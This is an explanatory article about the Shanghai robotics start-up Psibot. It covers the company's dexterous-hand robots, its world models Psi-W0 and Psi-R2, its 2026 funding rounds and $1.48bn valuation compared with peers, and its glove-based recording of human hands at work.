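# Psibot, its $1.48bn valuation and its world models for robots

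## Psibot and the idea of a world model for robots

Psibot (灵初智能, usually rendered as Lingchu Intelligence) is a Shanghai company that builds AI models for robots with human-like hands. It also designs the hands, the robots and the gloves it uses to record people at work. In July 2026, The Next Web's *China's Psibot hits a $1.48bn valuation betting on 'world models'* cited a Bloomberg report that the company was close to raising nearly $100m at that valuation. The company's head, Viktor Wang, forecast a "GPT-2 moment" within two years for embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. The funding round has since closed, raising more than $100m according to TechNode.

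According to its product manual, Psibot was founded in Beijing in September 2024. But its full name begins with "Shanghai", and its address is an AI business park in that city's Xuhui district. The company was still issuing press releases from Beijing in April 2025, so it most likely moved.

The robots in the manual move on wheels. The current one, ψ-SynRobot, has four omnidirectional wheels and two arms, each with a rated load of 5kg. Each arm ends in a dexterous hand, which has several separately moving fingers instead of the two jaws of a common factory gripper. The company's own hand has 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), 16 of them actively driven, and force sensors in the fingertips. The gloves are light exoskeletons that measure the wearer's finger joints. They are used to record people doing a job with their own hands and for teleoperation, in which a person controls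 a robot remotely, often to record training examples.

Psibot describes its strategy as "small full-stack". According to Hu's article *PsiBot makes robots*, for the business site Bamboo Works, the company controls the robot's structure, range of motion and degrees of freedom, while specialist suppliers produce the core components and do the manufacturing. Psibot spends its research money mainly on models and tools for collecting data. It also hopes to supply models and manipulation algorithms to other robot developers.

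Some of the suppliers are now shareholders. In 投中网's *独家｜千亿首富出手，王启斌又融数亿美元* (2026), an August interview by a Chinese venture-capital news site, the chief executive said that Lens Technology and Tuopu, two manufacturers that had just invested, could build Psibot products under contract, and that Lens would open some of its own operations to the robots this year. This gives a young company a cheap route to production, but it makes the same few firms its investors, contractors and test customers. The chief executive also said that Psibot trains models for general-purpose hands and does not work on industrial grippers.

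Psibot's first market is logistics and retail. Gasgoo's *2 Billion Yuan, Why Did State-Backed Capital Collectively Bet on This Robotics Startup?*, a March 2026 profile, gives the company's reasoning. Homes present too many unusual situations to be profitable soon, and factory data tends to stay within each factory. Warehouses have plenty of repetitive work that varies from item to item and still needs human fingers.

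### The people

Viktor Wang is almost certainly Wang Qibin, whom Gasgoo lists as founder and chief executive. This is an inference. Viktor Wang in The Next Web and Wang Qibin in 投中网 both speak as the head of Psibot, both set a target of one million hours of data for the year, and both have Lens and the carmaker Chery, or Chery's fund, as investors. Wang has worked in robotics and consumer electronics for more than two decades. He was president of JD.com's robotics business and vice president of products at Yunji Technology, and earlier worked at BlackBerry and Sonos.

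Sources disagree about who else founded the company. The Next Web credits three people: a Peking University dean, a robotics veteran of Alibaba and Tencent, and a Stanford scholar who studied under the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li. Gasgoo names Wang, Chen Yuanpei and Chai Xiaojie. Chai, who worked at Tencent, Alibaba and JD.com, matches the description of the robotics veteran, and Chen is the student of Li. The "dean" is probably Yang Yaodong, but Gasgoo describes Yang as an assistant professor at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence whom the company appointed chief scientist, not as a founder. If so, The Next Web's list omits Wang and includes an adviser in his place.

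ITBear's *从游戏少年到科技创业者，00后陈源培用人类数据为机器人构建“世界模型”* (2026), a profile of Chen, names the same three founders as Gasgoo, so that version is safer. But the profile introduces another discrepancy by naming Wen Ying as chief scientist. It is unclear whether Wen succeeded Yang or the two share the title.

Chen's history explains much of Psibot's technical approach. He started university in civil engineering, moved into robotics, and worked in Yang's group at Peking University, where he spent three months on a study of two-handed manipulation that ran many simulated robots in parallel on graphics processors. The method worked, but ITBear reports that it also convinced Chen that simulators reproduce friction, collisions and soft objects too poorly for robots to be trained in simulation alone, so he turned to recordings of human hands.

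### Picking up a box

Suppose a robot has to lift a cardboard box off a table. Its cameras and joint sensors produce an observation, which includes images, the angle of every joint and perhaps the pressure on each fingertip. A model called a policy takes in the observation and the robot's instruction and outputs an action, such as "close the fingers slightly and raise the wrist by a centimetre". The motors carry out the action, and the box rises, tilts or slides out of the grip. The sensors record the new situation and the cycle repeats, several times a second or faster.

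Engineers usually distinguish the observation from the state. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by Li and World Labs, the San Francisco company she founded, defines the state as a complete description of the world at one moment, including every object, position, velocity and property. No robot has access to the full state. An observation such as a camera image doesn't show the weight of the box or a patch of damp cardboard on its far side, though both are part of the state.

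Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and a written instruction such as "put the box on the shelf" and output robot actions. The two common ways to train a policy are imitation and reinforcement learning (RL). In imitation, a person lifts the box many times by teleoperation, and training adjusts the policy until its outputs resemble the person's actions. In RL, the robot learns by trial and error. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. Both methods are expensive, because teleoperation takes up a person's time and a robot's, and RL on a real robot involves many failed attempts, such as dropped boxes.

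A world model, a model that predicts how a scene will change, offers a way round some of this cost. In its strict form it is a probability distribution:

p(next state | current state, action)

The vertical bar means "given". For the box, the current state is "box on table, fingers around it", the action is "raise the wrist", and the output might give illustrative probabilities of 90% for "box in the air" and 10% for "box back on the table, slightly crushed". A policy maps a situation to an action, whereas a world model takes a situation and an action and predicts what comes next. Engineers call a world model that takes a proposed action as input "action-conditioned", to distinguish it from a model that only continues a video plausibly.

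Connecting the policy to the world model produces a simulated attempt at the task. The policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the result, and the policy chooses its next action from that prediction, until the box is on the shelf or has fallen. Engineers call one such run, real or simulated, a rollout. Predicted rollouts can be run thousands of times without breaking anything. But each prediction becomes the input to the next, so a small early error can grow into a large one. Because the true state can't be observed directly, models that learn from cameras usually predict the next observation, in practice the next frames of video, and don't represent weight and friction explicitly.

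Chen had already come across part of this idea at Stanford. ITBear describes a project there that defined each task by what happens to the object. Picking up a phone became "the phone follows this path" and opening a door became "the door turns on its hinge", with no mention of how a hand or a gripper should move. Such a description applies equally to a person and a robot, which is why it appeals to a company that wants to train robots from recordings of people.

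World Labs traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Reinforcement learning formalized the idea with its loop of action, state and observation, and neural-network researchers took up the term in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Three uses of one term

The phrase has since spread well beyond that formula. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, reported for the Associated Press that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of a company in the field, complained on a podcast this year that it was turning into a buzzword. LeCun's own definition, something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", is close to the formula.

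World Labs sorts the products by what they output. A renderer outputs images for people to look at, such as a drone shot of a city that does not exist or a game world that appears as the player moves. A simulator outputs state, with geometry and physics that a program can compute on. A planner outputs actions, so a VLA that controls a robot counts as a planner even if it never predicts anything about the world. Generated 3D scenes fall between the first two groups. World Labs' own product, Marble, produces both a scene to explore and the collision surfaces that a physics engine needs. The essay ranks simulation as the most consequential of the three. World Labs has a commercial interest in that ranking because it sells a step towards simulation, but the sorting is useful even to readers who disagree with the ranking.

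Wang has adopted these categories and told 投中网 that Psibot builds the planner and the simulator. The planner is Psi-R2, the policy that controls the robot. The simulator is Psi-W0, an action-conditioned world model that predicts what the policy's proposed actions would lead to. (Ψ0, or Psi-Zero, an open humanoid model with a confusingly similar name, comes from a different group.)

Psi-W0 fits the simulator category less closely than Wang suggests. He says it works with future frames, which are observations, so under World Labs' definitions it is closer to a renderer that accepts actions and is used as a simulator. World Labs expects the categories to merge, so the label matters little, but the difference in output is important because a generated video of the box leaving the table can look perfect when a real grip would have slipped. World Labs warns that renderers aim for visual plausibility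 rather than physical accuracy and should not be trusted for training robots. Much of the case for Psibot's approach depends on how far this warning applies to Psi-W0, which is an empirical question.

Psibot's investors and Chen also differ in emphasis. According to The Next Web, the investors describe Psibot as a world-model company pursuing something bigger than chatbots. In Machine Heart's *How PsiBot Uses 100,000 Hours of Human Data to Power Embodied Intelligence*, Chen calls world models tools for moving data from humans to robots, not the core of the work. His description seems closer to what the company does day to day.

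### From mahjong to video

Psibot's first release, Psi-R0, came out at the end of December 2024 and was not a world model. DoNews' *灵初智能* described it as an end-to-end model based on reinforcement learning that could coordinate two dexterous hands and handle changes of object and setting, particularly in e-commerce work. In an end-to-end model, one trained system turns sensor readings into movement, without hand-written stages in between.

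Psi-R1 followed in spring 2025. Psibot announced it on 29 April in *The Real VLA is Coming* (2025), but the company's later manual dates the launch to May, possibly because the model was not available until then. Psi-R1 was a vision-language-action (VLA) model with two layers: an upper model chose what to do, and a lower one controlled the movements. A component that Psibot called an "Action Tokenizer" linked them, and the company used reinforcement learning throughout.

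To demonstrate the model, the company had robots play mahjong with people. Players must draw, discard and arrange small tiles, which takes delicate handling, and plan several moves ahead. Psibot reported that the model kept up this mix of reasoning and movement for as long as 30 minutes, and placed the game at the top of its own three-level scale of difficulty. Level one was picking and placing in a static scene, level two was human-like grips in a changing scene, and level three added independent reasoning over long tasks.

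The demonstration lasted half an hour, which is long for a robot and answers the common complaint that robot demonstrations stop after a few seconds of action. It is a weaker answer to World Labs' objection that almost all such demonstrations take place in tightly constrained settings with few kinds of object. A mahjong table is a very constrained setting, since the tiles share one size and shape and stay on one surface. In the version listed in Psibot's manual, the robot and the table come as a single unit, with one depth camera at the top and two at chest height. The 2025 announcement doesn't give a success rate or the number of games played or tiles dropped. The demonstration is decent evidence that Psi-R1 could string together many similar grasps under the direction of a game-playing model, but it doesn't show whether Psi-R1 could handle a bin of mixed parcels.

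A year later the company changed the basis of its models. In March 2026 Gasgoo still described "small full-stack" as research centred on VLAs. Psi-R2 and Psi-W0 came out in April, and by August 投中网 was explaining the same slogan as centred on the world action model (WAM), a policy built on a video generator that predicts future video and robot actions together. Video is attractive because a model trained on it has had to predict how boxes move when somebody lifts them, while one trained on text and still images may have learned what a box is but has not had to predict its motion. World Labs notes that several robotics laboratories have shown, at least in concept, that a video generator can serve as the backbone for predicting the scene and the action at once.

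Wang plays down the break, telling 投中网 that whatever people call their models, the problem is still to get actions that generalise to new situations, and then to raise the success rate. Psibot also still uses reinforcement learning (RL), the method behind Psi-R0. When Psi-W0 predicts that an action from the policy will fail, Psibot runs further RL inside the predicted world, and trains the two models jointly.

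## The funding round and the $1.48bn valuation

Psibot disclosed its financing in three announcements, in March, April and August 2026. Some of the money came earlier. DoNews names the venture capital firms Hillhouse and Lanchi as investors from around the company's founding in 2024.

The 10 March announcement covered both an angel round, the usual name for a start-up's first outside money, and a Pre-A round, which comes before the first full venture round. Together they raised 2bn yuan, which Hu converts to $280m. Psibot did not give separate figures, so the split is unknown. Angel rounds elsewhere often raise less than a million dollars, so the names of these rounds are a poor guide to their size.

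Gasgoo's *Seeds*, a column on start-ups, lists the investors. The angel round drew China Development Bank Capital, Guozhong Capital, a media investment fund linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, and the investment arm of an unnamed listed company "worth hundreds of billions". Xuhui Capital, a Shanghai state-owned investor, led the Pre-A round. Two local state funds, the Liangxi Sci-Tech Innovation fund and Xi Venture Capital, and two commercial funds, Pufeng Capital and Timing Capital, also took part. Several existing shareholders put in more money.

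The April round came just after the release of Psi-R2 and Psi-W0. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported on 13 April that the investors were the state-owned SDIC Advanced Manufacturing Fund and Jingxi Ruiling. Beijing's state capital platform and the city's Mentougou district set up Jingxi Ruiling, and a Hillhouse firm helps to manage it, so one of Psibot's first backers was involved in this round too. Neither that report nor a second notice in Gasgoo's *Seeds* gives the amount raised.

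On 23 July, Bloomberg reported that Psibot had nearly finished raising almost $100m at a $1.48bn valuation. According to The Next Web's summary, the carmaker Chery led the round alongside Lens Technology, which supplies Apple and Tesla. The round closed in late August. TechNode's *Embodied-AI startup PsiBot raises over $100 million with industrial investors joining* (2026) lists six new investors: the car-parts maker Ningbo Tuopu, a fund backed by Chery Holdings, Lens, the games company 37 Interactive Entertainment, Wuhu Investment Holding Group and Fosun Fortune Capital. Zhuhai Technology Industry Group, already a shareholder, invested again.

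Chery and Lens are on both lists, but Chery's role looks different. In July the carmaker was reportedly leading the round. In August a Chery-backed fund was one of several investors, Tuopu was listed first, and the reports no longer mentioned a leader. Bloomberg's sources were probably using "Chery" as shorthand for its fund, and the other investors probably signed later or were not yet publicly known. Wuhu is Chery's home city, so the carmaker and its local government together may still account for a large part of the round.

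The sources also disagree about the amount raised. TechNode and DoNews both report more than $100m, while 投中网 reports 数亿美元 ("several hundred million dollars"). The smaller figure is safer because it also appears in the title of Psibot's own announcement. Psibot does not appear to have announced another round since then, or any plan to list its shares.

### What the price means

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. It can include the money that investors have just put in (post-money) or leave it out (pre-money). An investor's stake is the investment divided by the post-money valuation. If $1.48bn is a post-money figure, $100m buys

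100 ÷ 1,480 = 6.8% of the company.

If it is a pre-money figure, the new money has to be added first, and the stake is

100 ÷ (1,480 + 100) = 6.3%.

None of the reports specifies whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. البيان's *«بسي بوت» الصينية للذكاء الاصطناعي تقترب من تقييم 1.48 مليار دولار* (2026), a Dubai newspaper's summary of the Bloomberg story, describes the round as "raising" the valuation to about $1.48bn. That hints at post-money, but one verb in a translated summary is weak evidence. The difference changes the investors' stake by less than half a percentage point anyway. The size of the round matters far more. If 投中网 were right and the investors had put in, say, $300m, they would own about 20% of the company on a post-money basis.

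The valuation is also probably less exact than it looks. In July, Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) converted 93.5bn yuan to $13.8bn, or about 6.77 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, $1.48bn is almost exactly 10bn yuan, which fits 投中网's description of Psibot as a 百亿 ("ten-billion") unicorn (a private company worth more than $1bn). Most likely Psibot and its investors agreed on 10bn yuan or slightly more, and the third digit in $1.48bn came from the exchange rate.

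The new investors paid roughly $100m for some of Psibot's shares, and the $1.48bn valuation applies their price per share to every share, including the founders' shares, which did not change hands. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and staff receive anything if the company sells for a low price. Ordinary shares lack that protection and are worth less, so valuing every share at the preferred price tends to overstate what the whole company would sell for. The terms of Psibot's shares are not public.

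The price doesn't depend on current sales either. Suppose, for illustration, that an investor gives Psibot a one-in-ten chance of success and expects it to be worthless otherwise. The investor breaks even on average if success would make the company worth ten times today's price, or $14.8bn. If success takes five years and the investor wants a return of 20% a year, the company has to be worth about $37bn (1.48 × 1.2⁵ ÷ 0.1), and more if later rounds dilute the stake. An investor can therefore accept a $1.48bn valuation while thinking that Psibot will probably fail.

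### A total that does not add up

The Next Web and البيان both report that the July round brings Psibot's total funding to about $300m, but the separate rounds add up to more. The 2bn yuan from March is $280m at Hu's rate and $295m at July's rate. Adding the nearly $100m from July gives about $380m to $395m, not counting the April money.

Three explanations are possible, all of them inferences. The $300m may be the total before the July round, since 2bn yuan was worth $295m at July's exchange rate. In that case someone, perhaps Bloomberg's source, wrongly described that total as including the new round. Or some of the 2bn yuan may have been promised but not yet paid. Investors sometimes release money in instalments as a company reaches agreed targets, and if about $200m had arrived by July, the reported total would be right. The 2bn yuan may also have already included money from the April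 investors, whose names came out a month later. In that case the April money should not be added separately, but a gap of at least $80m would remain.

The first explanation fits the numbers best, though it requires a mistake in the original report or its source. Until Psibot publishes accounts, the total can only be estimated at between about $300m and a little over $400m, depending on the size of the April round. The difference matters because Psibot's plans depend on paying for a lot of recorded data.

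### Revenue

None of the reports on these rounds gives a revenue figure. In March, Hu wrote that Psibot had pilots in clothing warehouses but still had to prove that they could grow into mass deployments with meaningful revenue. By August, 投中网 was reporting that a small-scale commercial trial in logistics was complete.

Wang's answers in that interview give some idea of where Psibot's income could come from. Wang confirmed that algorithms for dexterous hands and data gloves were still the main lines of business. Asked whether the leading developers of robot models also buy data from Psibot, Wang replied that they are all building their own means of collecting it. Psibot is therefore unlikely to earn much from selling recordings to its strongest rivals, although smaller companies might still buy them.

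Psibot would need annual sales of about $148m for its valuation to be ten times revenue, which would already be generous for a company that builds machines. Hu cites estimates by the research firm IDC that humanoid makers worldwide sold about 18,000 robots for $440m in 2025, or roughly $24,000 each. At that average price, Psibot would have to sell about 6,000 robots a year, a third of the 2025 total. Its robots have wheels and elaborate hands and may cost more, and the company also hopes to earn money from software. Even so, today's market is too small to support the valuation, which depends on the market growing much larger.

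### What the investors get

The state funds have reasons to invest beyond the return, because backing such a company carries out government policy even if the shares do badly. Hu points out that the March announcement came during the Two Sessions, China's main annual political meetings, at which the government unveiled a Five-Year Plan with fresh emphasis on AI and robotics. Wang told 投中网 that the field is now one of six officially favoured industries of the future and that this had changed the mix of investors.

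Local funds usually also want jobs, taxes and suppliers in their own district. Psibot's lead Pre-A investor is named after Xuhui, the Shanghai district to which the company seems to have moved from Beijing. The investment and the move may have been part of the same deal. Such deals are common in China, but no source confirms this one. Public money from Beijing came later, through Jingxi Ruiling.

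Wang says Psibot chose its industrial investors deliberately. It mapped industrial companies and looked for partners in cars, consumer electronics and optical communications, three industries where Wang expects China to have a decisive advantage. Chery and Tuopu cover cars, and Lens covers electronics. Psibot already had two shareholders in optics: Innolight, which makes the modules that turn electrical signals into light, and YOFC, which makes optical fibre and cable. One of these two may be the unnamed listed company from the angel round.

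Tuopu has the clearest interest. It already sells parts for humanoid robots, including actuators, sensors, electronic skin and motor modules for dexterous hands. If Psibot's robots sell, Tuopu can supply components as well as assemble the machines, and it learns from working with Psibot what makers of robot hands need. Lens also has a robotics business. Its founder, Zhou Qunfei, has backed more than one company in the field, according to 投中网, so Lens does not need Psibot in particular to succeed. Chery gets a stake in a possible supplier of factory robots and an early look at how well they work.

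In return, Psibot gets production engineering to carmakers' standards and access to factories. The access may be worth more than the cash. Psibot argued for starting in warehouses on the grounds that factory owners keep their data private, but an owner with shares in Psibot has a reason to give it access.

The drawback is that some of Psibot's customers may also be its shareholders. The Next Web reports trials at a large logistics firm and at an unnamed "major fibre-optic cable maker", a description that fits YOFC. At an AI conference in July, Psibot showed a robot assembling and packing optical modules, which Innolight makes. ITBear quotes Wang naming optical modules as one of two areas for deployment this year. These matches make it plausible that a shareholder is hosting a trial, but don't prove it.

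An order from a shareholder is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected company, because the shareholder gains if the order pushes up the valuation. Such orders can also inflate sales. Lens could invest in Psibot, Psibot could pay Lens to build robots, and Lens could then buy some of those robots for its own plants. Both companies would report sales, although little money had come in from outside. There is no sign that Psibot has done this, but when it publishes revenue, the share from companies with no stake in it will be more informative than the total.

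Industrial shareholders have one advantage over a venture fund in judging the technology. Lens knows what a workstation costs to run and can see within weeks whether a robot keeps up with the line, while a fund manager may have seen only a demonstration. If these companies invest again after a year of trials, that will be better evidence that the technology works than their first investment.

The change of investors may also partly reflect a tighter market. When 投中网 asked Wang whether ordinary financial investors could no longer keep up, Wang acknowledged that some were feeling the pressure this year. Manufacturers may have filled part of a gap left by venture funds, though financial investors had not all gone, as the August round still included Fosun's venture arm and a games company.

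### The price beside its peers

Psibot's valuation is ordinary for the field. In February, Caixin's *China's AI² Robotics Raises Fresh Funds at Over 10 Billion Yuan Valuation* (2026) reported that a humanoid developer in Shenzhen was valued at just above 10bn yuan. A month later, the robot maker RobotEra announced that it had passed the same mark (ROBOTERA, 2026). Psibot's $1.48bn is also about 10bn yuan. Separate calculations of three companies' worth would be unlikely to land so close together, and 10bn yuan looks more like a threshold that founders and investors like to be able to announce.

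Other robotics companies have reached or sought valuations well above Psibot's. X Square Robot (2026) said it was worth more than 20bn yuan after four consecutive rounds, and described itself as the only company in the field backed by all four of China's leading internet groups. *LimX Dynamics hits a $2.2bn humanoid valuation* (Dina, 2026) covers another Chinese humanoid maker. *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m for its robot brains* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company, which develops models to control robots, was in talks at about twice Psibot's valuation only a year after its first large round. The two largest figures came in October, after Psibot's round had closed, in TechNode's *Robot maker AGIBOT nears new funding round at RMB 50 billion valuation* (2026) and Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026), which covers an American developer of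 robot models.

| Company | Valuation | Money in the round | Stake sold, if post-money | Status in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI² Robotics | over 10bn yuan (about $1.5bn) | over 1bn yuan | about 10% | closed, February | Caixin |
| RobotEra | over 10bn yuan (about $1.5bn) | 1bn yuan | just under 10% | closed, March | ROBOTERA |
| Psibot | $1.48bn (about 10bn yuan) | over $100m | about 7% | closed, August | The Next Web, TechNode |
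| LimX Dynamics | $2.21bn | $200m | 9% | closed, July | Dina |
| X Square Robot | over 20bn yuan (over $2.8bn) | four rounds, total unclear | – | closed, June | X Square Robot |
| Genesis AI | $3bn | about $500m | about 17% | in talks, July | Dina |
| AgiBot | about 50bn yuan (about $7.4bn) | 1bn–1.5bn yuan | 2–3% | nearly closed, October | TechNode |
| Physical Intelligence | about $20bn | at least $1bn | 5% or more | in talks, October | Dina |

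The companies differ too much for the table to show whether Psibot is cheap. Some mainly build humanoid bodies and others mainly build models, and the figures for RobotEra and X Square come from their own press releases. AgiBot's 50bn yuan valuation would rest on the sale of 2% or 3% of the company, so a very small group of buyers would set the price for everyone else. Psibot sold a larger share, but still less than a tenth.

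Wang told ITBear that investors value Psibot for its scarcity as a developer of models for dexterous manipulation. A month later, he told 投中网 that about five Chinese companies, Psibot "of course" among them, were seriously training such models, and that he thought none had a fundamental lead. The two claims are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, the valuation rests on the expectation that Psibot will pull ahead. Wang argues that it might because the early companies already have working systems for collecting and processing data, while newer rivals with excellent algorithms will need time to build the engineering around them.

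### Whether it is a bubble

Psibot raised its money in a year when investment in Chinese embodied AI rose sharply. Yicai, using figures from the data provider ITJuzi, put the total at 93.5bn yuan across 322 deals in the first half of 2026. Investment rose fivefold from a year earlier while the number of deals a little more than doubled, so the average deal grew to about 290m yuan ($43m). Yicai attributes the rise to advances in large language models, policy support and the hope that leading companies will soon list their shares.

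These sums look extreme compared with sales. Chinese companies raised $13.8bn in six months, about 31 times what the whole world spent on humanoid robots in 2025. The comparison is rough, since embodied AI covers more than humanoids, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap. Hu adds that most demand so far comes from entertainment, education, research and data collection. Robots bought for data collection are a particular worry because the buyers are often AI developers, or projects that serve them, spending money from the same boom. If investment stopped, robot makers would lose some of their sales.

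The rush to list suggests the same thing. Dina quotes the founder of LimX as saying that "listing is a must", and counts more than 100 Chinese humanoid companies racing to go public. GigaAI, another Chinese developer of world models, filed for a listing in Hong Kong in the same week as the report of Psibot's round. Caixin had already written in February that the sector's unicorns were hurrying to list before a predicted consolidation. Expecting a consolidation gives companies good reason to sell shares to the public beforehand, but it also makes those shares less attractive to buy.

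Wang told 投中网 that fundraising in the field had been crazy in the first half of the year, which he attributed to the field's new official status and the arrival of world models as a story. World models gave venture funds that had already backed a robotics company last year a reason to invest again. Psibot switched to world action models in those same months. The technical change was real, but it also put the company in the category that investors were looking for.

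The main reply is that current sales are a poor guide to an industry growing this fast. According to IDC, humanoid shipments rose 508% in 2025. The eventual market is the work that people now do with their hands, which is much larger than the market for robots that perform on stage. A company has to pay for data, computing and engineers long before it can sell into that market. On this view, low revenue is normal in the early years of such a business. Hu also sees companies starting to move from one-off hardware sales towards services and maintenance, which bring in money every year.

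The reply works better for one successful company than for the whole field. If humanoid sales doubled every year from 2025, they would reach $3.5bn in 2028, about a quarter of what investors put into Chinese companies in half of 2026. Over 100 companies cannot all win a large share of that, so investors as a group have probably paid too much, even if a few of them do very well. Psibot itself may not be overpriced, and its valuation is at the low end of the table. But a low price relative to its peers is reassuring only if the peers' prices are sound. October's higher prices don't help to establish that, because prices would rise in both a bubble and a real advance.

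Wang told 投中网 that some companies may fall behind in the first half of 2027 and that some will be in danger. He said the market was already cooling, which he considers healthy after two and a half years of growth. He predicted that companies that go public would split as self-driving car developers have, with some doing far better than others and those without strong technology or a working business model coming under heavy pressure. He told ITBear that to stay in front a company needs cheap data, fast improvement of its models and enough money, among other things, and that companies with nothing but exhibition demonstrations would gradually disappear.

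Psibot has more money than most start-ups of its age, but it has not disclosed its monthly spending, which will determine how long the money lasts. If Psibot needs another round during the shake-out that Wang predicts, new investors will be able to compare it with listed rivals, which must disclose their revenue, losses and dependence on large customers in their prospectuses.

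## Recording human hands at work

According to Gasgoo, Psibot planned to spend the 2bn yuan it announced in March mainly on deploying robots in logistics on a large scale and building a system to collect data. It has to collect the data itself because nobody has a ready-made stock of examples that could teach a robot to use its hands.

Language models had a large stock of existing text to learn from. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) says OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the internet. The research group Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of good, accessible text at about a thousand times that amount. Text also provides its own training examples, since the training software can hide the next word and have the model guess it. A training example for a robot needs camera images, joint positions and the movement that correctly followed,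 all recorded together, and until recently few people had any reason to record them. *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery* (2026), Psibot's own account of its models, adds that robots don't build up useful data through commercial use, whereas self-driving developers already have plenty.

According to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, Yao Maoqing, a partner at the robot maker AgiBot, told a Shanghai forum in July that robots might have 10,000 times less data than leading language models, or even less. Yao thought the industry might need about 100 million hours of data before robots could follow open-ended instructions and complete common tasks 70% to 80% of the time. Psibot has disclosed about a thousandth of that many hours.

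### Four sources of training data

Teleoperation is expensive but produces the most faithful recordings, because the robot can make every movement in them. Potter notes, however, that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes the recordings weakest on fine handling, and that only a fraction of the recordings prove useful.

Generating training data in simulation costs little once the simulator is built. Psibot's co-founder Chen Yuanpei shares the usual objection that simulated friction and soft materials are too unlike real ones. *MolmoB0T* (2026), a paper from the American research institute Ai2, is the best evidence that this matters less than roboticists thought. The researchers used scripted software to carry out tasks in simulated houses, varying the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions, and produced 1.7 million demonstrations. The resulting policy,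 MolmoBot, then controlled a real robot arm without any training on real-robot data. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 tabletop pick-and-place trials, held in four settings at two institutions, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data.

With 120 trials each, a gap of 40 percentage points is far too large to be luck. The paper credits the data, but its figures suggest that the model's design mattered at least as much. When the researchers trained a copy of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on the simulated data alone, it reached 46.5%, only about seven points ahead of π0.5. Most of MolmoBot's lead therefore disappears when the same data goes into an older design. It is still remarkable that simulation matched thousands of hours of real recordings.

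The tasks also suited a simulator. The training covered rigid objects and jointed objects such as drawers, and the paper describes soft objects and tasks with a lot of contact as open problems. When a mobile robot tried to open real doors, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, although hardware faults contributed to the failures. Clothes, bags and phone assembly, which Psibot cares about, remain largely untested.

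Ai2 (2026) argued that if simulation alone is enough, progress no longer depends on collecting proprietary datasets. That would undercut Psibot's main asset. Chen seems aware of the risk, telling Machine Heart that the two developments most likely to prove the human-data approach wrong were a huge advance in simulation and a company rich enough to gather data from a large fleet of its own robots.

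Web video costs almost nothing to obtain and shows a vast range of human activity. Deng and Zhou (2026) assembled a million hours of it in *HumanNet*. But Gasgoo points out that video doesn't capture weight, texture or force, and 一水 (2026) adds in *看了20万小时“人类干活实录”，机器人悟了* that a clip of someone folding clothes doesn't specify how far a robot's arm should turn or how hard its gripper should squeeze. Still, when Deng and Zhou further trained a vision-language model on 1,000 hours of first-person video from their collection, it beat the same model trained on 100 hours of robot data.

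Recording people with purpose-built equipment costs more than using web video and less than teleoperation. It captures real jobs, and instruments on the hands can add joint angles and touch, but the data still comes from human hands rather than robot ones. The American company Generalist has taken this approach furthest. *GEN-1*, its April 2026 announcement, describes more than half a million hours of data from wearable devices, with no robot data in pre-training (the broad first stage of training). On the company's test tasks, its earlier model averaged 64% with this pre-training, against 19% for models trained from scratch. GEN-1 averaged 99%, though better algorithms and reinforcement learning contributed. These are Generalist's own tests, but the first comparison is good evidence that robots can learn something useful from recordings of people.

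### From a worker's hands to a usable recording

Psibot launched its version, Psi-SynEngine, in December 2025. The system includes gloves, software for processing the recordings and a model for transferring them to robots. According to Machine Heart, some people wear the exoskeleton gloves, while others work bare-handed with cameras on their heads and wrists. The gloves are more precise, but the cameras are cheaper and easier to distribute. Psibot also combines the two.

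The glove measures finger joints mechanically, so it works even when an object hides the fingers from the camera. Before recording, staff use the glove to control a robot and calibrate the mapping between human and robot joints. Software later corrects drift in the measured positions.

Bare-hand video needs more reconstruction. First, a neural network determines whether each hand is in view and estimates its pose using MANO, a standard digital hand whose shape and joint angles depend on a few dozen numbers. These positions are relative to the camera, which moves with the wearer's head. Psibot therefore uses two existing tools, DPVO and Any4D, to recover the camera's movement and the depth of the scene. If R is the camera's rotation and t its position, the software can convert each point on the hand into fixed coordinates:

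p(world) = R × p(camera) + t

Without this step, if a worker turned their head by 10°, a hand 50cm from the camera would appear to move by about 9cm. Even an error of 0.1° in the camera's estimated angle shifts the hand's measured position by nearly a millimetre.

When a hand briefly leaves the picture, the software draws a smooth path between its last and next known positions. Psibot chose this method because it found the gap-filling module in HaWoR, an existing hand-tracking system, error-prone. A smooth path is a reasonable guess for a hand that swings out of view and back, but it would miss anything the hand did in between, such as picking up a tool.

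Software then labels the recordings and checks their quality, and people review the results only at the end. Psi-W0, the company's world model, helps score the recordings. According to Machine Heart, Psibot keeps a recording only if the world model can convert it and the resulting policy can carry it out without failing. This greatly reduces human checking. However, the models may reject a good but unusual movement because they have not learned it yet. Chen expects the filter to accept more variety as the models improve. Psibot has not disclosed how much it rejects.

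### How precise the glove is

PsiBot's manual lists two gloves. The lighter one, ψ-SynGlove Air, is for recording people as well as teleoperation. It has 22 angle sensors, takes readings 100 to 500 times a second, with a maximum of more than 1,000, and takes ten seconds to put on. It weighs 270g according to the specification table, but under 240g according to the text beside it. The 500g ψ-SynGlove Pro can also push back on the wearer's fingers with a force of up to 25 newtons, so a person controlling a robot can feel what it is holding.

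Psibot advertises "sub-millimetre" accuracy for its data-collection glove. But for both gloves, the manual gives a wrist-tracking error of less than 1mm when the hand is still and 1mm to 5mm when it is moving, as it does during work. It also gives an angle error of under 2° for the fingers, which adds to the wrist error. An error of 2° at the knuckle would move the tip of an 8cm finger by almost 3mm.

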